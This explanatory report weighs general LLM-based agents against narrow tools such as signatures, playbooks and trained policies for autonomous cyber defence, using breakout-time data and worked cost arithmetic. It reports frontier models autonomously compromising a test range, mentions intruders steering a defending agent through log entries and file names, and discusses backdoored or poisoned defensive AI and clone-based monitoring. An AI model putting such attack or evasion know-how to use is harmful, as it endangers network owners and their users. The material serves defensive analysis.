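# General AI Agents or Narrow Tools for Machine-Speed Cyber Defence: Adaptability Against Predictability

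## What is being compared, and why speed matters

Cyber defence means keeping intruders out of computer networks, finding the ones who get in, and limiting the damage. Software has long done part of this work alone. A firewall drops a suspicious connection without human approval, and a mistake does little harm. Bigger decisions, such as cutting a server off from the network or locking an employee's account, have traditionally waited for a person. Attackers now move faster than people can respond, so some organisations hand those decisions to software as well. Machine-speed delegation means letting software act before a person could review the decision. The idea goes back at least to the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2016, the first fully automatic defence contest.

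This report compares two kinds of software for machine-speed cyber defence. A narrow tool does one fixed job, such as matching known attack patterns, following rules, or running a policy trained for one network. A general agent is built on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, and investigates, plans and uses tools on tasks it wasn't specifically built or trained for. People who prefer narrow tools value their predictability, which means roughly that the owner can say beforehand what the tool will do, while those who prefer general agents value their ability to adapt.

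### An ordinary intrusion

In a hypothetical attack, an intruder signs in to a company's remote-desktop service at two in the morning as one of its accountants, using a password bought from a criminal marketplace. The intruder runs administration commands that come with the operating system, lists the other machines on the network, and copies login credentials from the computer's memory. These include an administrator's credentials, left over from a repair job. The intruder uses them to get into the file server, a step that security staff call lateral movement. The intruder then copies client records to a rented server abroad (exfiltration), and finally runs a program that encrypts every machine it can reach and displays a ransom demand.

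No malicious file appears until the last step, and the intruder never exploits a software flaw. Intrusions like this are common. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) classed 82% of its detections as malware-free. Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) found that weaknesses in identity (accounts, passwords and access tokens) played a material role in almost 90% of the company's incident investigations.

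### What each tool would do about it

An intrusion prevention system sits on the network's connections and compares passing traffic with signatures, which are stored patterns that identify known attacks or malware. It immediately drops any traffic that matches. The accountant's login matches no signature, because the password is right and the session looks like any other. If the intruder had broken into the file server with published attack code, the system could have blocked the attempt. It might still stop the exfiltration if the rented server's address is already on a list of criminal addresses.

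The endpoint tool has the next chance to detect the intruder. This program runs on each computer and inspects its files, processes and memory. It too uses signatures, along with rules about behaviour. A typical rule flags an unusual program that reads stored credentials, so an alert is quite likely when the intruder copies the administrator's login. The tool can then kill the process or isolate the computer. Many products add a statistical classifier trained on malware samples, which is still a narrow tool because it only scores files or processes.

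Such an alert can trigger a playbook, a fixed sequence of response steps that runs when a set condition holds. For example, if the endpoint tool reports credential theft on a machine that is not a server, a playbook might isolate the machine, disable the signed-in account and page the analyst on duty. Here, it would cut off the first computer and lock the accountant's account. Whether that ends the intrusion depends on whether the playbook's author thought of the administrator's credentials. *COHORT* (Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues, 2026) points out that even the AI-assisted platforms that run playbooks stay within a maintained set and do not work out new controls.

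A trained defender is a narrow tool that follows a policy learned by reinforcement learning (trial and reward in a simulated network) rather than written rules. A policy is a function, π(a | o), that gives the probability of each action *a* when the defender receives observation *o*. The observation might be a row of numbers recording which machines have raised alerts and which services are running. The actions might be to isolate a machine, clean it, or restore it from backup. Training repeats the simulation many times, deducts points for each compromised machine and each interrupted service, and shifts the probabilities towards actions that led to better totals. On the night of the intrusion, the defender might isolate the file server once the alerts resemble a pattern that preceded losses in training. It could not telephone the accountant, because that is not one of its available actions.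 Frydman and colleagues describe such policies as opaque and hard to move from one environment to another.

A general agent would start from the same alert and investigate. It might search the login records, find the accountant signing in from a new country, check whether the accountant is travelling, then search for other uses of credentials held on that computer and find the administrator's login on the file server. At each step, the language model uses everything gathered so far to write the next query or command, other software runs it, and the result is added to the model's input. If its permissions allow, the agent finishes by isolating both machines and disabling both accounts. Nobody wrote this sequence in advance, and a second run on the same alert might take another route. Frydman and colleagues say that language-model agents explain their actions and adapt to new settings better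 than learned policies do. They also warn of hallucinations, in which a model fabricates a threat or misses a real one.

An attack is unfamiliar to a tool when the tool has no signature, rule or training example for it. The best-known kind is a zero-day, which uses an unpublished flaw. CrowdStrike reported a 42% increase in flaws that attackers exploited before public disclosure. An intrusion using the accountant's password involves no such flaw, but it can be just as unfamiliar to a tool that only recognises files.

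### Detecting, deciding and acting

Detecting means noticing that something may be wrong. Deciding means working out what it is and how to respond, and acting means changing something on the network. An organisation can trust software with one of these tasks but not another.

Suppose ten attacks occur in a month and a tool raises 40 alerts, eight of which each point to a different real attack. Its recall, the share of real attacks that it finds, is 80%. Its precision, the share of alerts that are right, is only 20%, because the other 32 are false positives, alerts on harmless activity. If the alerts go to an analyst, this is a decent tool that wastes some of the analyst's time. If each alert instead triggers containment, meaning any action that limits an intrusion, such as isolating a machine, blocking an address or disabling an account, the same tool takes 32 wrongful actions a month. The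 harm from each depends on its blast radius, which is how many machines, users or services one wrong action can harm. Isolating a receptionist's laptop disrupts one person's work for a morning, while isolating the server that checks everybody's passwords may stop work across the company.

In a hybrid design, a general agent and fixed rules share the stages, each with defined authority, and people can keep a stage too. Frydman and colleagues built a system in which several language-model agents propose a countermeasure to an observed attack, write it as real commands for firewalls, switches and routers, and test it on an emulated company network while the original attack runs again. Of the countermeasures it generated, 46.7% both hindered the attack and left ordinary connections working. For a single agent with the same model and tools, the figure was 10.7%. A person still has to install any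 countermeasure on a live network, which seems right when more than half of them fail. The researchers used a small model, GPT-5.4 mini, so the rate may not indicate how well larger models would do.

### How much time there is

The usual measure of attacker speed is breakout time, the interval between first entry and lateral movement. In the invented case it runs from the accountant's login to the opening of the file server. CrowdStrike put the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes, and the fastest at 27 seconds. The company's averages for earlier years, which AlgeriaTech's *The Speed Metric That Should Terrify Every CISO* lists, were 84 minutes in 2022, 62 in 2023 and 48 in 2024. (CrowdStrike's own figure of 65% for the latest change refers to speed; the time itself fell by about 40%.)

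ReliaQuest, a second security company, reports a similar average breakout time of 34 minutes in its *2026 Annual Cyber-Threat Report* (2026). The fastest breakout it recorded took four minutes, and the fastest data theft took six. Each company sees only its own share of incidents, which may be why their fastest times differ so much. For less extreme cases of data theft, AlgeriaTech cites a Palo Alto Networks finding that attackers in the quickest quarter of incidents went from entry to exfiltration in 72 minutes.

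People take much longer. Containing a threat by hand takes up to 16 hours on average, against four minutes with AI and automation, according to ReliaQuest figures reported by SecurityBrief UK. ReliaQuest sells automated defence, so it has an interest in these figures, and "up to" an average is imprecise. But even if manual containment averaged two hours, it would come well after the average breakout. A lasting fix takes longer still. Frydman and colleagues estimate that experts need weeks to devise and check a countermeasure to one particular adversary.

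ReliaQuest describes attackers as divided between four-minute sprints and slow persistence, in which they quietly keep their access for a long time. An extra hour of human review usually does little harm against slow attackers, so the sprints are the main reason to delegate defence to machine-speed systems.

### What attacking agents can now do

Criminals have started to use agents as well. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attackers run agent software written for authorised security testing. According to the NCSC, the speed, scale, persistence and cost of attacks have changed, but none of the weaknesses involved is new and the tools give a typical attacker no new capability.

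The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports a laboratory test on a cyber range, a simulated network in which a model must plan and carry out a whole attack by itself. The range is the institute's hardest so far and imitates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The institute had planted a weak route for models to find in its earlier ranges, but it planted none in this one. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra still compromised the network in all 12 of its runs, and the older GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its runs that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time.

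Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model's median solve took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor. Its fastest solve took 5 hours and 18 minutes. The institute had spent five months building the range with help from the security firm SpecterOps. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen a model do on its ranges before.

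The range ran automated security controls but had no active defenders watching for intruders or responding to them, so the test does not show whether the models could have escaped detection or kept their access. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the other limits. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended, which put them roughly in the position of an attacker with a foothold but no login credentials. The institute had also switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users.

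An earlier outside test gives some idea of how the models might fare when defenders are looking for them. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the older Astra scored 100% on individual network-attack tasks but 52% on evasion, hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Zero Energy has moved that limit, and the institute regards its result as support for OpenAI's "Critical" rating. A model meets that rating if, for example, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal.

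How the models got in matters more than the 15 hours when choosing between defensive tools. A company with most of a day's warning could respond by hand, but it might get no warning if its tools recognise only published attacks.

### The two claims

Those who favour general agents argue that they stop attacks that signatures and fixed rules miss. They say that attackers with capable models can produce new methods with little effort, and that an intruder with a valid password matches no known attack pattern. To tell an accountant from someone using the accountant's password, a defender has to gather evidence from several places and reason about it before the intruder reaches the file server. The AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, a joint effort with the NCSC, lists uses for AI at every stage of this work: system hardening, better detection and investigation,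 and automated mitigation and response. The strongest form of the argument is that an agent that can work out in three minutes which accounts to disable should also disable them, because waiting for approval would lose the time the agent saved.

Others hold that only software with bounded behaviour should act without human approval. Every tool has an action set, the complete list of things it can technically do. If the list is short, the tool's owner can check each entry and estimate how far any damage could spread before switching it on. Nobody can write out the list for a general agent with a command line and an administrator's permissions. Defenders also have to keep the business running, and Frydman and colleagues observe that a control that disrupts an attack but breaks legitimate services cannot be deployed. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than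 defenders* that Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, has warned that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. On this view, a general agent may investigate and make recommendations freely, but the order to isolate a machine should come from a person or from a rule that somebody has checked.

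## The two arguments and what each assumes

Both claims are conclusions, and people often state them without the steps that lead there. Written out, the case for general agents is:

1. Many harmful attacks are unfamiliar to the narrow tools that organisations already run.
2. Narrow tools miss most unfamiliar attacks.
3. A general agent recognises many of those attacks and picks a containment that works.
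4. If the agent has to wait for a person, much of the harm happens during the wait.
5. So a general agent should act without waiting.

The case for bounded software is:

1. Owners should let software act without review only if they can estimate beforehand how much harm its mistakes could do.
2. They can make that estimate only if the software's behaviour has known limits.
3. Narrow tools have known limits and general agents don't.
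4. So only narrow tools should act without waiting.

The case for general agents doesn't account for wrongful actions. An agent that stopped every unfamiliar attack could still do more damage than the attackers if it isolated enough harmless machines. The case for bounded software depends on "known limits" meaning the same thing at every step, but the meaning usually changes.

### Three things called predictability

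Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security* that predictability covers wrong outcomes as well as right ones. For example, a smoke alarm that goes off whenever somebody makes toast is predictable, but it gives false alarms.

Software that defends a network can be predictable in three ways. It has a known action set if its owner can list everything it is able to do, a known response if the owner can say which of those things it will do when it receives a particular input, and known consequences if the owner can say what will then happen to the network and the people who use it.

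A playbook has a known set of actions and a known response. Suppose a playbook isolates any workstation where the endpoint tool reports credential theft, and the tool raises a false alarm on a workstation in the warehouse. Three years earlier, someone installed the program that prints delivery labels on that machine and told nobody. The playbook isolates the machine as written, the warehouse can't print labels, and the lorries stop. Testing the playbook would not have revealed the problem, because the missing fact was about the network.

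Arthur Holland Michel drew a related distinction for military AI in *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). A system is technically predictable if it performs as well in use as it did in testing. It is operationally predictable if people can anticipate its individual actions once they deploy it. A drone that maps tunnels might fly without a fault every time, but its operators can't know what it will do in the tunnels because they don't know what is there. A follow-up report, *Known Unknowns* (2021), argues that problems with data make some failures of autonomous systems both inevitable and impossible to anticipate.

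A trained defender also has a short action set, and it may well give the same response twice to the same observation, but that doesn't let anyone predict its response to an observation they haven't tested. Fifty machines that each either show an alert or don't can produce about a quadrillion different observations, too many to test them all. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) makes the general point that a small change in input can change a learned model's output chaotically, and that testers can't cover every condition. Anyone who counts trained defenders as bounded is therefore relying mainly on the action set.

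An owner can also give a general agent a known action set, by removing its command line and leaving it two or three permitted commands. The agent's response is harder to predict, because a language model normally picks each piece of its output at random, with some options more likely than others. *Agentic Security* (2026), which covers language models that test systems for weaknesses, describes two customers who rescanned unchanged code and got different numbers of findings. If a run contains L such choices, and each has a probability of at most κ of coming out the same way again, then two runs match at every step with a probability of at most κ^L. For κ = 0.95 and 20 choices, this limit is 36%. Handing ten of the choices to fixed rules raises the limit to 60%, which is why *Agentic Security* recommends taking decisions away from the model over making each one slightly less random.

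Agents are harder to test because their results can vary between runs. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that a test of an agent can pass in one run and fail in the next even if nothing has changed. An agent that wrongly isolates the mail server in 1% of runs has a 37% chance of completing a hundred test runs without making that mistake.

Matching at every step is a strict standard, though, since two human analysts could also reach the same answer by different routes. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) separately measure whether an agent succeeds or fails consistently on the same task and whether it takes the same path each time. An agent that fails every time gets a perfect score for consistent outcomes. The path matters to whoever audits a decision, but an employee whose laptop is disabled cares only about the outcome.

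Evidence on how consistently models perform security work is mixed. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), no model gave the same results across three identical runs. Google's Gemini came close, but most were about as consistent as a coin flip. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both old models by now, varied relatively little between runs on most kinds of incident analysis task. Incident analysis is closer than vulnerability detection to what a defending agent does, so general agents may be less erratic than their critics suppose.

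### Predictable to the attacker as well

An intruder can often foresee whatever the owner can. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, pointed out that a company selling a detector can't keep its signatures secret from intruders, and that the better intruders will vary their techniques to avoid those signatures. An intruder can buy the same endpoint product, rehearse the attack on a spare machine, and adjust it until no alert appears.

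An intruder who knows how a tool will respond can even use that response to cause damage. If a playbook disables any account after ten failed logins, an intruder can lock the finance department out on the last day of the quarter just by entering wrong passwords.

An organisation can make a narrow tool harder to rehearse against by writing rules for its own network instead of relying on the product's standard ones, or by varying the tool's thresholds at random. Intruders can also rehearse against a general agent if they have access to the same commercial model. They might learn that it catches the attack in, say, six runs out of ten, which is less useful than knowing for certain that no alert will fire, but some attackers will accept that risk. An intruder can also try to influence an agent through the log entries and file names it reads, since the intruder writes some of them.

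### When acting without review pays

The case for bounded software asks owners to estimate the harm of mistakes in advance. With a few numbers, they can turn that estimate into a rule. Let *p* be the probability that an alert points to a real attack, *B* the harm that a right action prevents, and *C* the harm that a wrong action does. Acting prevents *B* with probability *p* and costs *C* with probability 1 − *p*. It pays on average when

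*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, that is, when *p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*).

If the system does not act at once, a person usually decides later, so *B* should include only the harm done before that person could step in. Suppose wrongly isolating a laptop does 5 units of harm. Against ransomware attackers who move through the network in minutes, isolating the laptop at once might prevent 100 units, so the threshold is 5/105, or about 5%. Against an intruder who sits quietly for months, acting an hour sooner might prevent only 5 units, which raises the threshold to 50%.

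When attacks are rare, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alerts. Axelsson imagined a small office network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records, for a total of 20 malicious events. Suppose a detector catches 90% of them and raises a false positive on one harmless event in 10,000. It produces 18 true alerts and about 100 false ones, so only 15% of its alerts are right. People judge a detector by its accuracy and forget how rare attacks are, a mistake Axelsson named the base-rate fallacy in intrusion detection.

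At 15%, the rule permits isolating the laptop during a fast attack. Over the day, isolating a laptop for each alert would prevent 18 × 100 = 1,800 units of harm and cause 100 × 5 = 500. But suppose the same detector's alerts concern a server that the whole company depends on, where a wrongful isolation does as much harm as the attack would (*B* = *C*). The threshold is then 50%, so the rule would not let the detector isolate the server. Acting on every alert would do more than five times as much harm as it prevented.

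Catching a larger share of attacks hardly increases the proportion of alerts that are correct. A detector that caught every attack but had the same false positive rate would still be right in only 17% of its alerts, whereas cutting false positives tenfold would raise the figure to 64%. Axelsson concluded that detectors are limited more by their ability to suppress false alarms than by their ability to recognise intrusions. He expected this to remain true because faster computers produce more harmless records. AI-driven attacks could raise the proportion of correct alerts by making malicious events more common. If these rose from 20 a day to 200, the original detector would also be right in 64% of its alerts.

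This arithmetic supports general agents better than the argument about novel attacks does. The odds that an alert is real are 18 to 100. To raise them to even, an agent needs evidence about 5.6 times as likely to appear in a real attack as in a false alarm. A login from a country the accountant has never visited might be enough. By spending three minutes checking travel records, an agent could justify an action on the server that the alert alone would not justify, whether or not the attack was new.

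Sending every alert to a person isn't a safe fallback. Axelsson cites studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggesting that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half its warnings are false. Acting on every signal is costly and ignoring signals makes the detector useless, so *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (2008) proposes waiting-time policies for responding to them. Waiting works better against a patient intruder than against one who breaks out in 27 seconds.

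### Where the probability comes from

The rule depends on an accurate *p*. In the example, the owner could work out 15% by counting past alerts. When a general agent investigates and reports 80% confidence, that figure doesn't come from a count. It is still useful if the agent is calibrated, meaning that it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80%. Rabanser and colleagues treat calibration as its own part of reliability. They tested 15 models on two sets of general tasks, found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability, and named consistency and predictability as the areas most in need of research. Newer models may do better. A harder problem is that the researchers deliberately left out adversarial attacks. An agent that is well calibrated on ordinary days could still be badly wrong when an intruder manipulates the evidence.

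Learned detectors have had the same trouble for longer. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) why machine learning worked so well for spam and product recommendations but was so rarely used in working intrusion detection. Their main answer was that machine learning is good at finding things that resemble its training examples. A spam filter can learn from many examples of spam and ordinary mail, but a new attack has no examples, so developers train a detector on normal traffic and treat everything else as suspect. This works only if the training data cover everything normal, and real traffic is far too varied for that. Most unusual events are harmless, and even when a detector correctly flags one, an analyst must still work out whether it is malicious. Mistakes also do more harm in intrusion detection than in book recommendations, where a bad suggestion wastes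 a few seconds.

The paper won an award for lasting influence, according to Corelight (2020), a network traffic analysis company that Sommer and Paxson helped to found. A recent experiment shows that the problem persists. Atif and Ali (2026), in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, trained detectors on traffic from one network and tested them on traffic from another. In the training data, different machines had generated the harmless and the malicious traffic, and each packet contained a counter that depends partly on the sender's operating system. A detector could therefore score almost perfectly by using the counter to recognise the machines, without learning anything about attacks.

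Even without the counter, XGBoost, a detector that combines many decision trees, scored 0.997 on the original network and 0.05 on the new one (on F1, a scale from 0 to 1 that combines recall and precision). After Atif and Ali removed seven more columns of data, its score on the new network rose to 0.81, while its score on the original network stayed at 0.997. Testing only on the original network would not have shown that the detector had gone from nearly useless to fairly good on the new one.

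A defender of general agents can reply that Sommer and Paxson were writing about systems that learn what normal traffic looks like, whereas a large language model has learned from a great deal of writing about what attackers do and can assess whether an event makes sense for an accountant at two in the morning. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025), a survey, credits such models with semantic understanding and adaptability to new threats. It also reports that few people use them on raw network traffic, which is very different from natural language. The reply is therefore stronger for login records, commands and emails than for packets. For example, Atif and Ali's own language model flagged 78% of harmless traffic on the unfamiliar network, although it beat XGBoost when attackers disguised their traffic. The researchers had trained this small model only to classify,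 so the result is weak evidence about an agent that can investigate.

### A model of the choice

A toy model with invented numbers can combine the two arguments. Suppose a narrow tool stops 85% of familiar attacks and 20% of unfamiliar ones, while a general agent stops 60% of both. For each attack on the network, the agent takes two more wrongful actions than the narrow tool. Let *u* be the share of attacks that are unfamiliar, *L* the loss from a missed attack, and *C* the harm of one wrongful action, as before.

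The narrow tool stops a share 0.85 − 0.65*u* of all attacks. The agent's advantage is therefore 0.60 − (0.85 − 0.65*u*), or 0.65*u* − 0.25, and each attack stopped saves *L*. The extra wrongful actions cost 2*C*. The agent does better when (0.65*u* − 0.25)*L* exceeds 2*C*, that is, when

*u* > (0.25 + 2*C*/*L*) / 0.65.

| Harm of one wrongful action relative to a missed attack (*C*/*L*) | Unfamiliar share above which the agent does better |
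|---|---|
| 0 | 38% |
| 0.01 | 42% |
| 0.05 | 54% |
| 0.10 | 69% |
| 0.20 or more | never |

Even if wrongful actions do no harm, the agent is the better choice only when more than a third of attacks are unfamiliar, because it does worse than the narrow tool on familiar ones. If each wrongful action does a fifth as much harm as a missed attack, the agent can't do better than the narrow tool even when every attack is new. So a company whose staff can manage for an hour without a laptop and a hospital whose wards depend on every terminal could rightly buy different tools, even if they face the same attackers.

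The result is sensitive to the inputs. At *C*/*L* = 0.01, an agent that stopped 70% of attacks instead of 60% would need only 26% of attacks to be unfamiliar. A narrow tool that stopped 40% of unfamiliar attacks would raise that figure to 60%. The second change is quite plausible, since an old rule can catch one step of a new attack, such as copying credentials from memory. Developers can also write broader signatures, but Axelsson notes that these raise more false alarms.

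Assuming only two extra wrongful actions per attack favours the agent. On Axelsson's network, with two intrusions a day, that means four extra mistakes among a million harmless events. An agent that acted on all 118 alerts would take about 50 wrongful actions per intrusion. Compared with a narrow tool that took none, it would be the better choice only if a missed attack did more than 125 times as much harm as a wrongful action.

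Nobody knows *u* for a given network with much confidence, and the evidence in the previous section is mixed. The NCSC says AI-assisted attackers are exploiting no new weaknesses, but most of the intrusions CrowdStrike sees involve no malware for a file signature to match. *u* can also change. If most companies rely on the same narrow tools, attackers have good reason to develop methods those tools don't recognise, which would raise *u*. This may be the best long-term argument for general agents.

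### What averages hide

One error that hits a thousand machines can do more harm than a thousand separate errors, but the threshold rule and the crossover model treat them as equal because both add up expected harm. Suppose a company's support staff can restore 50 laptops a day. If a tool wrongly isolates a thousand laptops one at a time over a year, each user loses perhaps half a day, and the company loses 500 working days. If it isolates all thousand in the same minute, the last user waits 20 days and the average user about ten, so the company loses about 10,000 working days. That total leaves out the added harm of having so many people unable to work at once, such as phone calls going unanswered.

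A rare disaster can change whether a routine action is worth taking. For the laptop, again with *B* = 100 and *C* = 5, suppose one wrongful isolation in a thousand causes a company-wide outage that costs 10,000 units. That adds 10 to the average cost of a mistake and raises the threshold from 5% to 13%, just under the 15% in the worked example. If one mistake in 500 causes the outage, the threshold is 20%, and the software should no longer isolate laptops on a raw alert. An owner could easily see no outage in a year of testing and be unable to tell which rate applied.

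Narrow tools are especially prone to this kind of error because they are consistent. If a faulty rule matches a harmless file on one computer, it matches that file on every computer that has it. Several mass outages have come from faults that spread through security software in a similar way. A general agent that investigates each machine separately may make more scattered mistakes, but copies of the same model share blind spots, and a single agent with an administrator's permissions can disable every account. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason. Averaging would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

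Limiting how many machines a tool can isolate in an hour helps with either kind of software. It also gives an owner some control over consequences without having to foresee them.

### Delegation without trust

Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi (2019), in *Trusting Artificial Intelligence in Cybersecurity, a Double-Edged Sword*, approach the same problem through the idea of trust. They define trust as delegating a task with little or no control over how the other party does it. Reliance, by contrast, keeps some control, including the power to stop the task. Trust is reasonable when past behaviour is a good guide to future behaviour, but they argue that this condition fails for AI in cyber defence. A system may have a clean record even though an attacker has slipped false examples into its training data or planted a backdoor that leaves it working normally until a chosen trigger appears.

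Taddeo and colleagues accept delegating cyber defence to AI on three conditions. The supplier must develop the system in-house with data it has collected and checked itself, and must train it against simulated attacks. Somebody must also monitor the system continuously against a clone, an identical copy running in a controlled environment, with an alarm that goes off if the two behave differently. Taddeo and colleagues admit that smaller companies may not be able to afford all three conditions, but want them met in full for national security and critical infrastructure.

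One reply is that the argument applies more widely than its users may want. It concerns systems that learn, so it counts against a trained defence system or a malware classifier as much as a general agent, and only signatures and handwritten rules are exempt. It might even apply to employees. A company can't prove that its network administrator will behave tomorrow as he did last year, so it limits his permissions, keeps logs and requires a second person's approval for drastic steps. This is reliance in the sense that Taddeo and colleagues recommend.

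Timing is a more serious difficulty, because the power to stop a task is of little use if the task is over in four seconds. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes a related problem in military systems. When an opaque system only gives advice, a person must decide before anything happens, but a system with authority to act may make mistaken engagements that nobody could have foreseen. In a network, however, the owner can often undo a mistake. Reconnecting a laptop takes a minute, so the owner keeps some control after the event, although the time lost while it was disconnected can't be recovered. This favours delegating reversible actions first, whether to a general agent or a narrow tool.

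The conditions fit general agents badly. Few defenders could train a large language model in-house, so almost all would depend on a commercial supplier. The clone test also relies on two copies doing the same thing when nothing is wrong. Taddeo and colleagues suggest that any divergence could raise the alarm once a system meets the other two conditions, but two healthy copies of a general agent will often take different steps by chance, causing frequent false alarms. A monitor could instead check each proposed action against a list of what the agent may do, to which machines, and how often. This check works the same way however the agent arrived at its proposal, and a fixed rule can carry it out in milliseconds.

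## How fixed rules and trained defenders handle unfamiliar attacks

The case for general agents assumes that narrow tools miss most unfamiliar attacks. The survey *Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) goes further by listing an inability to detect unknown attacks among the limitations of signature tools. Holm (2014) tested this claim in *Signature Based Intrusion Detection for Zero-Day Attacks*, noting that people often made it without testing it.

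Holm ran 356 severe attacks against Snort, a widely used intrusion detection system, using an old official rule set. Because the rules were old, their writers could not have known about the flaws used in 183 of the attacks, which were therefore zero-days for Snort. The rules should in theory have covered the other 173. Snort detected a mean of 17% of the unknown attacks and 54% of the known ones, or roughly 31 and 93 attacks. After examining how Snort had caught the unknown attacks, how easily an attacker could evade the signatures responsible, and how prone those signatures were to false alarms, Holm gave a conservative estimate of 8.2% for unknown attacks, or about 15 of the 183.

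So the absolute claim is false, but the weaker one that the argument needs holds up well for this tool. The figure for known attacks is more surprising. In the previous section's toy model, the narrow tool stopped 85% of familiar attacks and 20% of unfamiliar ones, and the general agent did better once 54% of attacks were unfamiliar. With Holm's detection rates of 54% and 17% instead, that threshold falls to 11%, assuming a wrongful action does a twentieth as much harm as a missed attack. This overstates the change, because Snort is only one of several narrow tools on most networks and the agent's 60% is still an invented number. But the choice can depend as much on how many known attacks the rules catch as on how many new ones they miss.

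### Why an old rule can catch a new attack

Suppose a program crashes whenever someone enters a username longer than 64 characters, and an attacker publishes code that uses the crash to take over the machine. A signature that looks for the exact bytes of that code stops working when the next attacker changes a few of them. A signature that flags any username over 64 characters catches every attack on this flaw, including those nobody has written yet. A signature that flags machine instructions in any username field would also catch attacks that exploit the same mistake in programs the rule's author has never heard of.

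Many products include very broad rules. Shoaib, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit*, describe web application firewalls that match requests against generic rules for whole classes of attack, such as injection, in which an attacker hides a command in an ordinary input field. In Holm's test, Snort caught unknown attacks that asked for sensitive files or commands, contained a long run of do-nothing instructions, or interacted with a login mechanism. Esler (2013), in *Re: Zero day attack protection*, a message to the Snort mailing list, wrote that the team behind Snort's rules quite often found that an existing rule already covered a new vulnerability. The team called this prior coverage and added a reference to the old rule. However, Cisco warned in *Detecting Zero-days with SnortML* (2024) that signatures may miss unknown variants even of known flaws, though it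 was promoting a machine-learning addition to Snort at the time.

Narrowing a rule reduces false alarms but makes it miss more variants of an attack, as *RuleAutoPilot* (2026) points out. Lists of criminal addresses are the narrowest rules, and they lose coverage when attackers move to new servers. Fieldwork reviewed in *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) found that security teams tend to respond to false alarms by adding exclusions to their rules, which they seldom revisit. Each exclusion may be sensible when added, but the gaps accumulate. *The Exclusion Ratchet* also cites an experiment in which researchers evaded nearly half of the widely deployed rules they targeted on a live company network. Canale's simulation likewise found that tuned rules lost recall on new types of attack.

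An attack can also be unfamiliar to a signature tool because it is too old. *ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* (2026) describes replaying 323,154 packets of traffic from an old botnet, a network of hijacked computers, through Suricata, a system similar to Snort. Suricata had a current public rule set, with 475 signatures for botnets and their control servers and 853 for trojans, but none of its signatures fired. *ML Defender* points to earlier research suggesting that maintainers retire signatures for old threats as they add new ones. It adds that even rules from the botnet's time would have required prior knowledge of how that particular botnet communicated.

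### Before and after disclosure

The best-known measurement of how long zero-days survive is now historical. In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) used records that the antivirus company Symantec had collected from 11 million real computers between 2008 and 2011. For flaws that had since become public, they found the malicious files that Symantec's later signatures tied to each flaw, then searched old download records for when those files first appeared. A file that appeared before anyone disclosed the flaw indicated a zero-day attack.

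Bilge and Dumitras found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. Attackers had used the flaws for an average of 312 days before disclosure, with a range of 19 days to 30 months. The researchers regard these durations as lower bounds because their records began only in 2008. Their method also missed about eight known zero-days a year, including attacks through web pages and files that weren't programs, and it could not find flaws that remained secret.

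But most of these attacks were rare, with 15 of the 18 flaws affecting fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. After disclosure, the volume of attacks on a flaw rose by a factor of as much as 100,000. An ordinary company in those years was therefore much more likely to be attacked through a recently disclosed flaw than through a zero-day, and how well it fared depended on how quickly someone wrote a rule.

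Shoaib and colleagues measured that delay for 45 flaws disclosed between 2019 and 2025, most of them in web applications and internet-facing devices. By September 2025, 37 of the 45 had a rule in at least one of three major public collections. In 33 of those 37 cases, working attack code was public before the rule, by a median of 22 days. Until the rule appeared, defenders who relied on published rules had none written for an attack that anyone could download, although a generic rule might still have caught it.

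Shoaib and colleagues also ran rules from Splunk, a company whose software searches security logs, against recorded attacks on all 45 flaws. Splunk's rules for specific flaws detected 32 of them, or 71%. This figure overstates how well the rules work, because the recordings for 33 of the flaws were Splunk's own, and Splunk tests its rules on them before release. The researchers made the recordings for the other 12 flaws. Splunk had rules for three of these, and two of those rules detected the attacks. That is 17% of the 12, the same as Holm's rate for unknown attacks, though 12 flaws are too few for a firm estimate.

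Rules are also missing for many attack techniques, not just for individual flaws. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) identifies 42 techniques that hospitals and other health organisations should prioritise. Rules in Sigma, a public format for log searches, exist for 12 of them (29%).

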